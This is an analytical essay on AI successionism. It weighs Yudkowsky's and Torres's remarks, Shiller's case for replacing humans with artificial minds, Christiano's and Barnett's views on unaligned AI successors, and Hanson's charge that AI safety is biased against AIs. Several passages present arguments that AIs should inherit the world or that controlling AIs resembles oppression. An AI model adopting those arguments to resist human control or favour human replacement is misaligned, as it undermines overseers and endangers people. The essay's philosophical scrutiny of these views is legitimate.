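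In late 2024, Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't concerned about "being replaced by a better organism", according to Truthdig. "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better," he said. MIRI (2025) notes that he also objects to the phrase "AI risk", because nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

### The "too sad" remarks

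Critics' favourite quotations come from early 2023, when Yudkowsky answered listeners' questions after appearing on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. *Transcript*, a written record of the session, includes the exchange that led to them. One of the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams, asked him to imagine that humanity was still alive in a hundred years and coexisting with something like a superintelligent AI, and to explain how that had happened.

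Yudkowsky disliked the word "coexistence", which he thought came from a poor analogy with humans and cows. He said that any "glorious transhumanist future" would come from people solving alignment, and that the superintelligences in it would be "quite nice" to any humans still alive.

He then said he had "basic moral questions" about whether it would be ethical to have human children when people could have transhuman ones. He saw a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. But he compared deliberately having an ordinary child to having "a very crippled child" when the parents could just as easily have had one who wasn't. He wondered whether humans in their present form should be around, and whether they were "kind of too sad in some ways". He described a happy future of "beings of light having lots of fun" in a computing network powered by the Sun. He said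 there might be enough sentiment to clear all the humans off the Earth and leave it as a park.

In October 2026, Torres cited these remarks as a sign that there may be "*ethical* reasons to get rid of us", and described Yudkowsky as asking whether humans are too sad "to keep around". The words "to keep around" are Torres's own, not part of the quotation from Yudkowsky, and they change the question to what should be done with people who already exist. Yudkowsky was talking about which children to have, and had just described existing people who stay human and never grow old. In that future nobody has to die, and ordinary humans would become rarer because parents stopped having them.

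Yudkowsky's suggestion that it may be wrong to bring people like us into the world is still alarming. Torres calls it eugenics, and the charge is partly fair. Eugenicists also ranked possible children and thought people had a duty to produce the better ones. They often used force too, which Yudkowsky didn't propose. But a moral view that treats ordinary children as a kind of injury could easily become policy if its supporters had enough power. Even talk of "letting" existing people stay as they are implies that someone else might have refused.

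Of all the remarks, the one about the park sounds worst out of context. Truthdig presents it as a callous suggestion and repeats it as a large pull quote. In the transcript, Yudkowsky had just mentioned taking the Sun apart, presumably for materials. Turning the Earth into a park was the sentimental alternative, and he imagined keeping the Sun going artificially so that the park would last. The article leaves that part out. Since he had said the superintelligences would be nice to people, he most likely meant that the humans would move somewhere else, perhaps into the computing network, though he didn't mention anyone who would rather stay on Earth.

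Torres's version also leaves out two remarks about other people's opinions. After asking whether humans were too sad, Yudkowsky laughed and said he had friends who "disagree with me so much about this point". He also said this future was always the point for "everyone who's been in this for a long time", then corrected himself: "Maybe not literally everyone, but like, the whole old crew." Torres ends the quotation just before the correction, and then writes that everyone in the AI safety camp has always been fighting for this.

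The correction matters because the word "everyone" extends Yudkowsky's hopes to the rest of the field. Without that word, he is describing the group he started out with, and the early Extropian posts suggest he is largely right about them. Most people who now work on AI safety joined much later.

The remarks support much of what Torres says about Yudkowsky himself. He imagined that successful alignment would lead to a posthuman civilisation with few biological humans, perhaps none. The survival of *Homo sapiens* as a species doesn't seem to be among his top priorities. But he wants the people alive now to go on living, if possible for a very long time, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he would get rid of them.

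### Would he sacrifice humanity?

Truthdig also quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that is harder to defend. In a conversation with Faggella, he imagined that "sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable way" to create godlike superintelligences that cared about each other, were aware of the world and had fun. "I would ultimately make that trade-off," he said, but he insisted that no one faced that choice.

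Torres writes that he would "happily" make the trade, but he didn't say "happily." Philosophers also use extreme hypothetical choices to find out what someone values, and a person who would sacrifice one city to save a continent isn't an enemy of that city. But in the usual examples, the sacrifice saves people who would otherwise die. This trade would kill eight billion people, without their agreement, to create new beings. Most people would call that monstrous even if it worked perfectly.

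Yudkowsky would make that trade, so he counts as a successionist under certain conditions. So does Sutton, who said human extinction would be OK if humans were really holding the universe back. Yudkowsky's conditions are more demanding, because he requires the successors to be kind and to enjoy their lives. His answer also shows that Torres is partly wrong about him, because he does care about the people who would die, or there would be nothing to trade. But Torres is right that he thinks a sufficiently wonderful future could outweigh their deaths.

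In practice, Yudkowsky differs from Sutton in what he expects to happen. Sutton expects AI successors to be good for the world and tells people not to resist, while Yudkowsky expects them to be worthless and wants everyone to stop. He would also prefer a slower route. The Trajectory's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the page for Faggella's podcast interview with him, presents human augmentation as a safer way to AGI. The plan is to make people smarter first, because they already have human feelings and values, and let them deal with the harder problem.

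A voter who dislikes Yudkowsky's idea of paradise has good reason not to want him to decide what comes later, but can still support the halt he is asking for, because it would keep people alive and leave that decision to others.

### How far these statements can be generalised

The views on record are not a representative sample of AI safety advocates. They come from people who write books, blog or appear on podcasts, and those who enjoy speculating about the far future are more likely to do so. Many other advocates test models for dangerous abilities or advise governments on regulation, and they can do that without ever publishing an opinion on whether AI should replace humans. Some may privately share Yudkowsky's hopes but think it unwise to mention them, and others may find the subject silly.

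The record of AI safety advocates' views is distorted in both directions, because critics collect the most startling remarks they can find, while organisations that want signatures write statements that almost anyone can accept. In a brief report on his own circle, Yudkowsky said that the old crew all hoped for the same future, but that some of his friends strongly disagreed with him about whether ordinary humans should be part of it.

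## Concern for digital minds as a shared premise

Yudkowsky could consider trading humanity for happy superintelligences only because he thinks a machine's happiness might count as much as a person's. Many longtermists agree, and so do successionists like Faggella, who wants the successor to have rich experiences. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that people with such views at AI companies may risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines. Whether these views lead that far depends on people's other beliefs, above all about whether humans and digital minds could share the world.

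### Three beliefs about minds and value

People on both sides tend to believe that minds could run on computers. Brains seem to work by passing signals between cells, and a machine that passed the same signals in the same pattern would behave as a person does. It would be strange if the machine felt nothing merely because its parts were silicon. This argument makes the belief plausible but doesn't prove it, and some philosophers think experience requires living tissue.

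They also tend to accept impartial concern, the principle that equal interests count equally. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two founders of AI safety, jointly endorsed a version of it for digital minds in 2014, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) repeats it.

Total utilitarians add that one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total, so creating a happy person improves the world just as cheering up an unhappy one does. Digital people could make that total enormous. Torres cites longtermists' estimates that at least 10^58 of them could live in the universe.

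Someone can believe that digital minds are possible and that their interests count without seeing a reason to create them, just as people can love children without wanting more of their own. Total utilitarians do see a reason, because they think adding good lives increases total welfare and so makes the world better. Their view also explains why many longtermists find extinction so terrible. Henry Sidgwick, who held this view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". But if only the total matters, it makes no difference whether humans or machines live the good lives.

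Some successionists don't rely on any of this. Verdon's argument is about energy, and Sutton's is mostly about the history of the universe.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) uses beliefs like these to argue for replacing humans with artificial minds. Shiller assumes that people will one day be able to build artificial minds with whatever morally important traits they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

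His main moral principle is that people should make future generations much better off when they can do so by giving up comparatively little, even if this changes who those generations are. He includes the last clause because almost any large policy changes who is born. If a country keeps burning coal, people take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children. A century later, someone living in the hotter world can't complain that the policy made her worse off, because without it she wouldn't exist. Yet most people think it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain.

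If it is wrong to bring about a much worse-off population for a small benefit, Shiller sees no good reason why it would be acceptable to refuse a small sacrifice that would bring about a much better-off one. He adds that most large policies do the future some good and some harm, so nobody could justify them if only the harm counted.

He then applies the principle to AI, arguing that human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, that artificial ones could come much closer, and that both use up land, energy and materials. He concludes that once people can build such creatures and support them more efficiently than humans, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to free resources for the artificial creatures.

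The phrase sounds more violent than what he has in mind. He rules out forcing the change on anyone, wouldn't ban anyone from having children, and isn't asking anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would dwindle over several generations or stop having biological children, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He doesn't say whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing" to do.

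Shiller considers whether people could improve themselves instead, but replies that starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need food and space. He answers those who value humans for the variety they add by saying that artificial creatures could be far more varied. He also says that people could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities, which would avoid extinction.

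His principle applies only if present people would lose comparatively little. For many people, having no children or grandchildren would be one of the greatest losses of their lives. Artificial descendants might console some of them, but others would refuse the substitute, so voluntary replacement would fall well short of human extinction.

Shiller also assumes that the alignment problem can be solved, so that developers could reliably make AIs that are wise, caring and happy. Safety researchers say nobody yet knows how to do this. He thinks there is "something selfish" about the fear of uncontrollable machines, but his argument doesn't support building machines whose character their makers can't choose. He invites sceptics to read the paper as a refutation of one of its assumptions.

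Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça make a milder proposal that doesn't require anyone to step aside. They suggest creating artificial successors as insurance in case humanity dies out. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their proposal, raises the worry that it accepts extinction too readily instead of concentrating on preventing it. But a person could support creating successors and also work to prevent extinction.

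### Minds that need less and gain more

Shulman and Bostrom ask how strong the claims of digital minds might become. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and they describe several ways digital minds could qualify. Software is quick to copy, and a digital mind might need far less energy than a human body. It might also think thousands of times faster than a person, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

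A digital mind might also enjoy life more than a human does. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pains more intense than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Designers needn't copy this imbalance. If wellbeing consists of getting what one wants, they could even build a mind whose only desire, that there be at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied. This example seems to count more against that theory of wellbeing than in favor of building such a mind.

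*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two cases. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but then count rapid copying as a way to produce one. A million digital minds with ordinary needs are like a large, poor country, whereas a single mind that feels a million times as much as a person is unlike anything anyone has met. Someone who adds up wellbeing can ignore the difference, but it matters a great deal to someone who compares individuals' claims one at a time, because no member of the million has a stronger claim than a human does.

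Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would want people to give them everything and "let humanity perish" if humans were no longer useful. They don't endorse this, but they show that more familiar principles could also leave humans badly off. Digital minds could be copied quickly, so if a government paid the same basic income to every human and every digital mind, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If each of them also had one vote, the digital minds would soon outvote humans.

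Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

AI Frontiers' objection that AIs would get the cosmos while humans lived in "a terrarium" is a little unfair, because the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and a 0.01% share would be at least ten million of them. A better objection is that nobody may be able to guarantee the split. AI Frontiers predicts that utilitarians who had to choose between human survival and a vast amount of AI happiness would almost certainly choose the AIs. It bases this on the logic of utilitarianism and the social ties between AI company leaders and effective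 altruism, but these don't show how any particular person would choose.

Shulman and Bostrom agree that the bargain would be harder to keep than to describe. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, and they ask whether it would be wrong to engineer minds to consent. They think this may be acceptable, partly because a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there is no natural default.

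### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on sharing. Suppose that the 8 billion people now alive count as 8 units of value, and that AIs using all the available resources would count as 100 units if they had experiences that mattered and nothing if they didn't. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance they would have such experiences.

Replacement is then worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 units on average, and keeping humans alone is worth 8. If these were the only options, someone with impartial concern would favour replacement, despite a 90% chance of leaving a world with no value. But suppose keeping humans alongside the AIs reduced the AIs' potential value by only 10 units. Coexistence would then be worth 8 + 0.1 × 90 = 17 units on average, much more than either.

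More generally, suppose the chance that AIs have experiences that matter is *p*, and keeping humans lowers the AIs' potential value by *c* units. Replacement is worth 100*p* and coexistence is worth 8 + *p*(100 − *c*), so coexistence is better whenever *p* × *c* is less than 8.

| Chance that AIs matter | Cost of keeping humans | Replacement | Humans alone | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 8 | 12.5 |
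| 10% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 8 | 53 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 | 8 | 89 |
| 10% | 85 | 10 | 8 | 9.5 |

Replacement would be as good as coexistence only if the loss from keeping humans reached 80 units with the chance still at 10%, or if the chance reached 80% with the loss still at 10 units. If the chance is below 8%, replacement is worse even than keeping only humans.

If the probability that AIs matter is 90%, replacement scores 90 and coexistence scores 89. A strict total utilitarian would have to prefer replacement, but hardly anyone else would end humanity for a gain of about one percent. Even someone certain that AIs mattered would prefer coexistence if they gave the wellbeing of existing people more than 1.25 times the normal weight. If coexistence were impossible, they would prefer keeping humans only if that weight were more than 12.5 times normal.

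A strict utilitarian still faces the problem with larger numbers. Suppose AIs could be worth a million units, the chance that they matter is 10%, and humans keep 0.01% of the resources, which reduces the AIs' potential value by 100 units. Replacement then has an expected value of 100,000 units and coexistence 99,998. But humans with that much wealth would probably be better off or more numerous than today, which could easily make coexistence the better option.

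The ranking also changes if AIs might suffer. Suppose AIs whose experiences matter have a 60% chance of being miserable and a 40% chance of being happy to the same degree. With the other numbers at their original values, coexistence would be worth only 6.2 units, and the best option would be not to build the AIs.

Torres's doubt that coexistence would last matters most to people who think AIs probably don't have experiences. If the chance that they do is 5%, lasting coexistence is worth 12.5, humans alone 8 and replacement 5. People should then avoid creating the AIs if they think an attempt at coexistence has more than a 60% chance of ending in replacement.

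### Whether unaligned AIs would be worth anything

In the example, AIs that matter morally usually have good lives. Safety advocates worry about AIs whose goals nobody intended, and longtermists disagree about how bad it would be if such AIs inherited the universe.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, argued in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable that people confuse caring about an AI's welfare with being happy about whatever it chooses to do. A conscious AI might be able to suffer, in which case mistreating it would be wrong, but it might still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's best-known comparison, in which people who would welcome any AI descendant imagine a grown child but could just as well imagine an "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe"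 in pursuit of something like profit.

Christiano also warns that developers could train AIs to seem sympathetic. People might then feel like monsters for doubting an AI, even if it was much better at appearing human than at wanting good things.

Even so, he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He counts an AI as one if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. His main example is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation. It might be no worse than ours, and he feels that people should treat it as they would want aliens to treat them. He admits that parts of this argument are "completely insane". He guessed, with great uncertainty, that good successors could recover about a quarter of the value lost by building unaligned AI.

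A prominent safety researcher has described circumstances in which he would hand the universe to an unaligned AI. Critics could reasonably quote that, but he calls such a handover a Plan B and thinks people should strongly prefer aligned AI, because it would leave them free to decide later.

Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, is much less worried about unaligned AI. He thinks alignment research may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian. He argues that consciousness probably evolved more than once, since octopuses and humans both seem to have it and their last common ancestor was a very primitive worm. Sophisticated AIs may therefore well be conscious too. He also expects AIs to pick up human ideas about value because developers train them largely on human writing.

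He adds that very few humans are utilitarians. People mostly spend money on themselves and their families, and many would rather preserve a forest than replace it with a data centre full of happy minds. AIs that served such people might produce no more total happiness than AIs with goals of their own.

Barnett is right about human priorities, but his other evidence is weaker. Octopuses and humans both have neurons and bodies to protect, but AIs might become very capable without anything similar. He also concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences.

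In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the AI Frontiers essay, one commenter argues that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wanted flourishing AI successors would need to solve alignment first. Another replies that such a system might be very good at looking after its own wellbeing.

Barnett thinks people misapply Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which recommends putting survival far ahead of speed. If an asteroid killed everyone, the universe might stay empty, but AIs that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation. So extinction caused by AI might not lose the whole future.

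That is an important difference, but the stakes in Bostrom's calculation are so large that it may not change the advice. If the AI civilisation would be 90% as valuable as a human one, then on Bostrom's figures, reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point would be worth a delay of one million years instead of ten million. A century's delay for the same reduction would not be worthwhile only if the expected values of the two civilisations matched to within one part in 100,000. Barnett could answer that nobody knows which civilisation would be better, but that is a good reason for a utilitarian to try to find out first.

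He doesn't judge AI only by total happiness. He thinks alignment is clearly valuable to people who care about those now alive, and that human extinction would be bad mainly because all those people would die. But he opposes long delays, because advanced AI might make people much richer and cure ageing. He draws on a model by the economist Chad Jones. In some versions of the model, the benefits of AI justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. In versions where extra wealth soon stops mattering much, the acceptable risk is far lower unless AI also greatly extends lives.

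In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett predicts that unaligned AIs will campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with people rather than take over violently, and that people may be better off as a result. His forecast depends on AIs continuing to respect property when they no longer need to.

### Doubts, rights and existing value

Even without Barnett's optimism about unaligned AIs, uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious might seem enough to rule out replacement. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports experts' forecasts and their reasons. One reason given for doubt is that AI systems lack brain waves. Another response says that pleasure and pain are unlikely in artificial neural networks but very likely in copies of whole brains. Experts who think consciousness depends more on what a system does than on what it is made of tend to expect digital minds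 sooner.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) also considers digital minds with strong desires but few conscious experiences. Whether such a mind got what it wanted could matter a great deal if wellbeing means satisfying desires, but might not matter if wellbeing requires experience.

These doubts lower the probability in the worked example, but someone who multiplies small probabilities by enormous values could still favor replacement. If AIs could be worth a million units, a one-in-100,000 chance that they mattered would give replacement an expected value of 10. If sharing were impossible, that would still be more than the 8 units for humans.

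Rights are a firmer obstacle. If killing people violates their right to life, as Alexander holds, the killer can't make up for it by creating happier beings. Shulman and Bostrom note that many ethical theories treat giving away one's own property as generous but not required, and giving away other people's as wrong. Rights therefore rule out conquest and the seizure of everything humans own, but not Shiller's proposal, which involves no force, or a slow decline that results from billions of private choices.

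Some views in population ethics also remove the reason to create successors. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is "about making people happy, not making happy people". On his view, AIs that never exist lose nothing, so the 100 units they might have enjoyed are no reason to build them. People's deaths would still matter even if happier beings replaced them.

But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view gives people no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, a conclusion most people would reject. A milder version gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. A third version holds that people should avoid creating miserable lives but have no duty to create happy ones. Anyone who accepts this third version would see creating a new AI civilisation as a moral risk with little possible benefit.

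These views protect existing people better than they protect humanity's survival. Torres notes that Narveson, too, would see nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from a theory on which an act is wrong if it breaks a rule that nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, a rule permitting extinction would be acceptable if the extinction did no involuntary harm to people now living. Once digital minds exist, they count as existing beings too. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar, who sees the strong moral claims posthumans might have as a reason not to create them.

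The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different reason to keep humanity. He argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something slightly better. For example, a museum wouldn't burn a good painting to make room for a slightly better one. Cohen thought that someone who cared only about the total value of the museum's collection would be missing part of what it means to value a painting.

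Shiller grants that sceptics might say human value can't easily be replaced. But he mostly answers objections about what humans contribute, such as variety, and artificial creatures might contribute more of that. He attributes any remaining attachment to humanity to bias, whereas Cohen would see attachment to particular things as part of caring about them. Cohen's view wouldn't single out humans, because it would equally protect a digital civilisation that already existed.

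But Cohen didn't think existing things should be preserved no matter what else is lost. And since everyone now alive will die eventually, his argument supports keeping longer-lasting things such as families, languages and ways of life. These could change a great deal over a thousand years without anyone destroying them.

### Keeping options open

Even a strict total utilitarian has a reason to wait, because keeping humanity alive preserves the option of creating successors later. If people replace humanity with successors that turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

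If sharing is impossible in the worked example but researchers can find out whether AIs have experiences before anyone decides, waiting is worth 17.2 units, compared with 10 for immediate replacement. There is a 10% chance that AIs have experiences, in which case a utilitarian chooses replacement and gets 100 units, and a 90% chance that they don't, in which case humans stay and provide 8 (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2). This assumes that waiting loses little value and that research can determine whether AIs are conscious, which may not be possible.

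A commenter made the same case to Barnett, saying that total utilitarians should support alignment, and perhaps a pause, because people could still choose to let AIs spread later. Barnett answered that this arbitrarily prioritizes human values. He doesn't think delay is neutral, because people now alive will die and a new generation will replace them in any case.

He is right that waiting does harm, especially to people who might die before AI can cure them. But the argument requires only that future people will be able to learn more and act on it, not that human values are special. Another commenter noted that the argument is weaker if those people would spend nearly everything on their own consumption whatever they learned. Nobody can be sure that humanity would use the chance well, but keeping it is better than risking everything on a guess about machine consciousness.

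The same argument would let people choose replacement later. It supports waiting, but waiting protects humanity permanently only if the people who eventually decide want humanity to continue.

### How far the premise leads

A strict total utilitarian can accept the arguments about consciousness, bad goals and keeping options open, because they concern how much wellbeing there will be. They can also support rights as useful rules, since people would live in fear if others might kill them for the greater good. But they can't treat rights as more important than a large enough gain in wellbeing, give existing people extra weight or keep humanity simply because it exists. If they knew that AIs would be happier and that sharing was impossible, they would have to accept replacement.

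Most longtermists can consistently care a great deal about the distant future and still think it is wrong to kill people to improve it. Some also doubt that any one moral theory is right, and Shulman and Bostrom think such uncertainty is a good reason to set aside resources for existing humans.

Yudkowsky's hypothetical trade assumes coexistence is impossible, so it is the case in which impartial concern is most likely to favour replacement. Even then, safety advocates who share his concern for digital minds don't have to make his choice unless they also think happier beings can make up for the killing.

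Concern for digital minds can lead a safety advocate to want a future with many of them, and even to let them have most of its resources. But it supports replacing humans only if the advocate also thinks that AIs would make better use of the resources humans need, and that no obligation to people outweighs that benefit.

A more immediate difficulty is how to treat the AIs that developers are trying to control. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AIs merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. A safety advocate could face that problem without considering whether AIs should replace humans.

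Many people reject the premise. Some, like Brad Carson, see AI as a tool. Others accept that AIs might have feelings but don't think AIs should count equally with humans. AI Frontiers favours Eigenism, the theory that people should give more weight to the wellbeing of those more closely connected to them. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that the theory gives each extra copy of a mind so little weight that creating vast numbers of tortured copies might be barely bad. But a person can reject both Eigenism and impartial concern and still oppose a technology that might kill everyone they know.

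## The charge that AI safety is biased toward humans

People who accept impartial concern can also use it to argue against AI safety. If it is wrong to discount a pig's pain because of its species, it seems just as wrong to discount a digital mind's welfare because of what the mind is made of. Yet many AI safety advocates want AIs to keep serving human values and humans to keep the power to switch them off. If one group of humans planned to treat another group like that, nearly everyone would call it oppression.

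Larry Page made the charge with the word "speciesist", and Richard Sutton makes it when he objects to treating powerful AIs as slaves. Peter Mawhorter, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, compares common excuses for controlling human-level AI with old excuses for slavery. He responds to the claim that only beings with souls count by saying that religious doctrine once denied souls to the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

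But caring equally about someone's interests doesn't require giving them equal power. Parents can care about a toddler's happiness as much as their own and still decide when the toddler goes to bed. Someone who thinks AIs matter as much as people could want to control them for now, because nobody knows what they would do with power. The comparison supports only temporary control, since toddlers grow up. A plan to keep AIs subordinate forever, whatever they turned out to be like, would need a better justification.

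### From animals to digital minds

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, in a leaflet he circulated in Oxford. He argued that scientists since Darwin have accepted that humans are animals, so it is odd that people still draw such a sharp moral line between themselves and other animals. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975).

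Singer asks for equal consideration of interests, not equal treatment. A slap that would hurt a baby might hardly bother a horse, so people should compare the pain rather than the slap. A pig has no interest in voting, so denying it a vote doesn't wrong it.

Peter Singer doesn't think all lives are equally valuable. He and Helga Kuhse wrote that killing humans is usually more serious than killing other animals because of traits such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy. None of these traits is biological by definition, so a digital mind might have them all. By this standard, such a mind could have a stronger claim to life than a pig, or even than a newborn baby, who isn't yet self-aware.

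It is harder to tell whether a digital mind has any interests. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that many philosophers think some kind of consciousness is enough for moral status, but that nobody knows how to test for it. Unlike a pig, a chatbot doesn't have nerves and a brain much like ours, so someone can doubt that it suffers without being prejudiced against it.

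The charge is also harder to apply to beings that don't exist yet. Ryder and Singer defended animals that were already in laboratories and sheds and had interests whether or not anyone cared. A digital mind that nobody builds has no interests, so nobody wrongs it by not building it. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence therefore isn't discriminating against anyone, at least until there are digital minds that the ban would harm.

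People who build digital minds will choose, to some extent, what those minds want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in following moral rules. Diverting the boulder doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never exists. But Carlsmith adds that present-day AI training doesn't create minds from scratch like this, so it raises more serious worries about brainwashing. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, caution that people can't always apply current human norms to beings so different from themselves.

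An argument from animal ethics also helps opponents of succession. The philosophers R. M. Hare and Gary Varner defended humane farming partly by treating animals as replaceable. If a farmer painlessly kills a happy hen and raises another just as happy, there is as much happiness as before. Delon argues in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* that their case fails by their own theory, which supports alternatives to animal farming. Successionists who want to replace humans with happier minds think about people much as that farmer thinks about hens. Anyone who finds this attitude wrong towards hens can hardly accept it towards people, so rejecting speciesism can count against replacing humans.

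### Robin Hanson's version

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, has argued for years that AI safety is unfair to AIs. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) wrote that people teach their children values but are often revolted by brainwashing so extreme that children can no longer question what they have learned. He also argued that controlling AIs' values would require either every team to agree on good values or the first successful team to stop all the others. He was wary of this concentration of power and called the approach "value totalitarianism", though he admitted it deserved consideration.

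Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, argued that people are so willing to "other" AIs, or treat them as threatening outsiders, because they are prejudiced against the idea of a "metal mind" and afraid of change. He thought these fears grow because people don't know what future AIs will be like.

Hanson set out his main argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* in August 2023. He argues that future AIs will be "literally our descendants", not the kind of strange and powerful rivals, living alongside people, that evolution has taught them to fear. He uses "genes" for whatever parts of a person shape the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and he thinks most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music and law. AIs will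 tend to pass these tendencies on to the AIs they build, and so carry on people's genes. Hanson concludes that an instinct to fight them would be a "huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson compares AIs to people who settle in space. Someone might want to stop anybody from leaving Earth because space is so big that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone back home. Hanson thinks this reasoning is confused. No space settlers exist yet, and any future ones will be descendants of people on Earth, so evolution gives no general reason to favour descendants who live on Earth over those who live in space. He thinks AIs will likewise be descendants of humans, spreading out into the space of possible minds.

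The argument gives too much weight to natural selection. Contraception also goes against natural selection, and hundreds of millions of people use it without feeling that they have made a mistake. Hanson could reply that he is only explaining why a certain instinct misfires. That might be a reason to distrust an instinctive fear of machine minds, but people can also fear AI because they have looked at the evidence and think it might kill them.

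His definition of a descendant is also very broad. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about the evolution of culture, accuses him of missing a basic distinction. A teacher passes on a lot of culture to her pupils, but nobody would tell her that, because the pupils are her descendants too, it doesn't matter if they murder her children. And if a few companies build the AIs that inherit the world, most people's languages and customs may contribute very little to them. The comparison with space has a similar problem, because settlers in space could be anyone's great-grandchildren. It would also be sensible to delay the launch if there were good evidence that the settlers would bomb the Earth.

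Hanson's argument is hard to reconcile with Singer's. Singer thinks biological kinship has no bearing on how much a being's pain matters, whereas Hanson asks people to side with AIs because AIs are kin. Hanson is still asking people to favour their own kin, but with an unusually broad idea of who counts as kin.

### Whether human values would drift anyway

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) is a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published the day the book came out. Hanson says they argue that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill everyone. He says they also think minds capable of joy are rare, so the AIs that took over would probably have little of value in their lives.

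He replies that this argument would condemn any descendants who changed, including human ones. Natural selection and culture will keep changing people, and nobody can predict the result. If unpredictable change leads to murder and joylessness, people should be just as frightened of their own great-great-grandchildren.

Some people told Hanson that AIs would change faster than humans. He answered that human culture also changes quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than how much the creatures involved experience. But clock time matters to people who are alive now. Nobody would live through the whole of a thousand-year change that left values unrecognizable, but if the same change took five years, it would disrupt the plans of eight billion people.

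Hanson also doubts that joy is rare, that training reveals nothing about what a mind will want, and that people must exert all their influence early. They might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like. In a discussion of the review, Falk Lieder argued that even the book's examples of surprising desires were predictable. Humans like artificial sweetener, for example, because it triggers the rough detector for sugar that evolution gave them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. If Lieder is right about the simpler cases, developers could foresee some of the ways training will go wrong, but Grunewald's examples suggest that they would miss others.

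How much human values can change is partly a question for historians and anthropologists. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases two of Hanson's debates on the subject. Hanson tells the AI researcher Katja Grace that anthropology shows humans to be very malleable. When she says that core values such as experiencing happiness have changed less, he answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do today. Someone might not mind hip hop dying out if people still had music, or music dying out if they had something similar. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where such substitutions should stop.

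The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives Hanson a good answer in the second debate. He says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, because something seems consistent in how humans have adapted to their circumstances. People in every known culture have had bodies that get hungry, and nearly all have loved somebody. A machine needn't share any of that, so its values could differ from ours much more than any past society's have.

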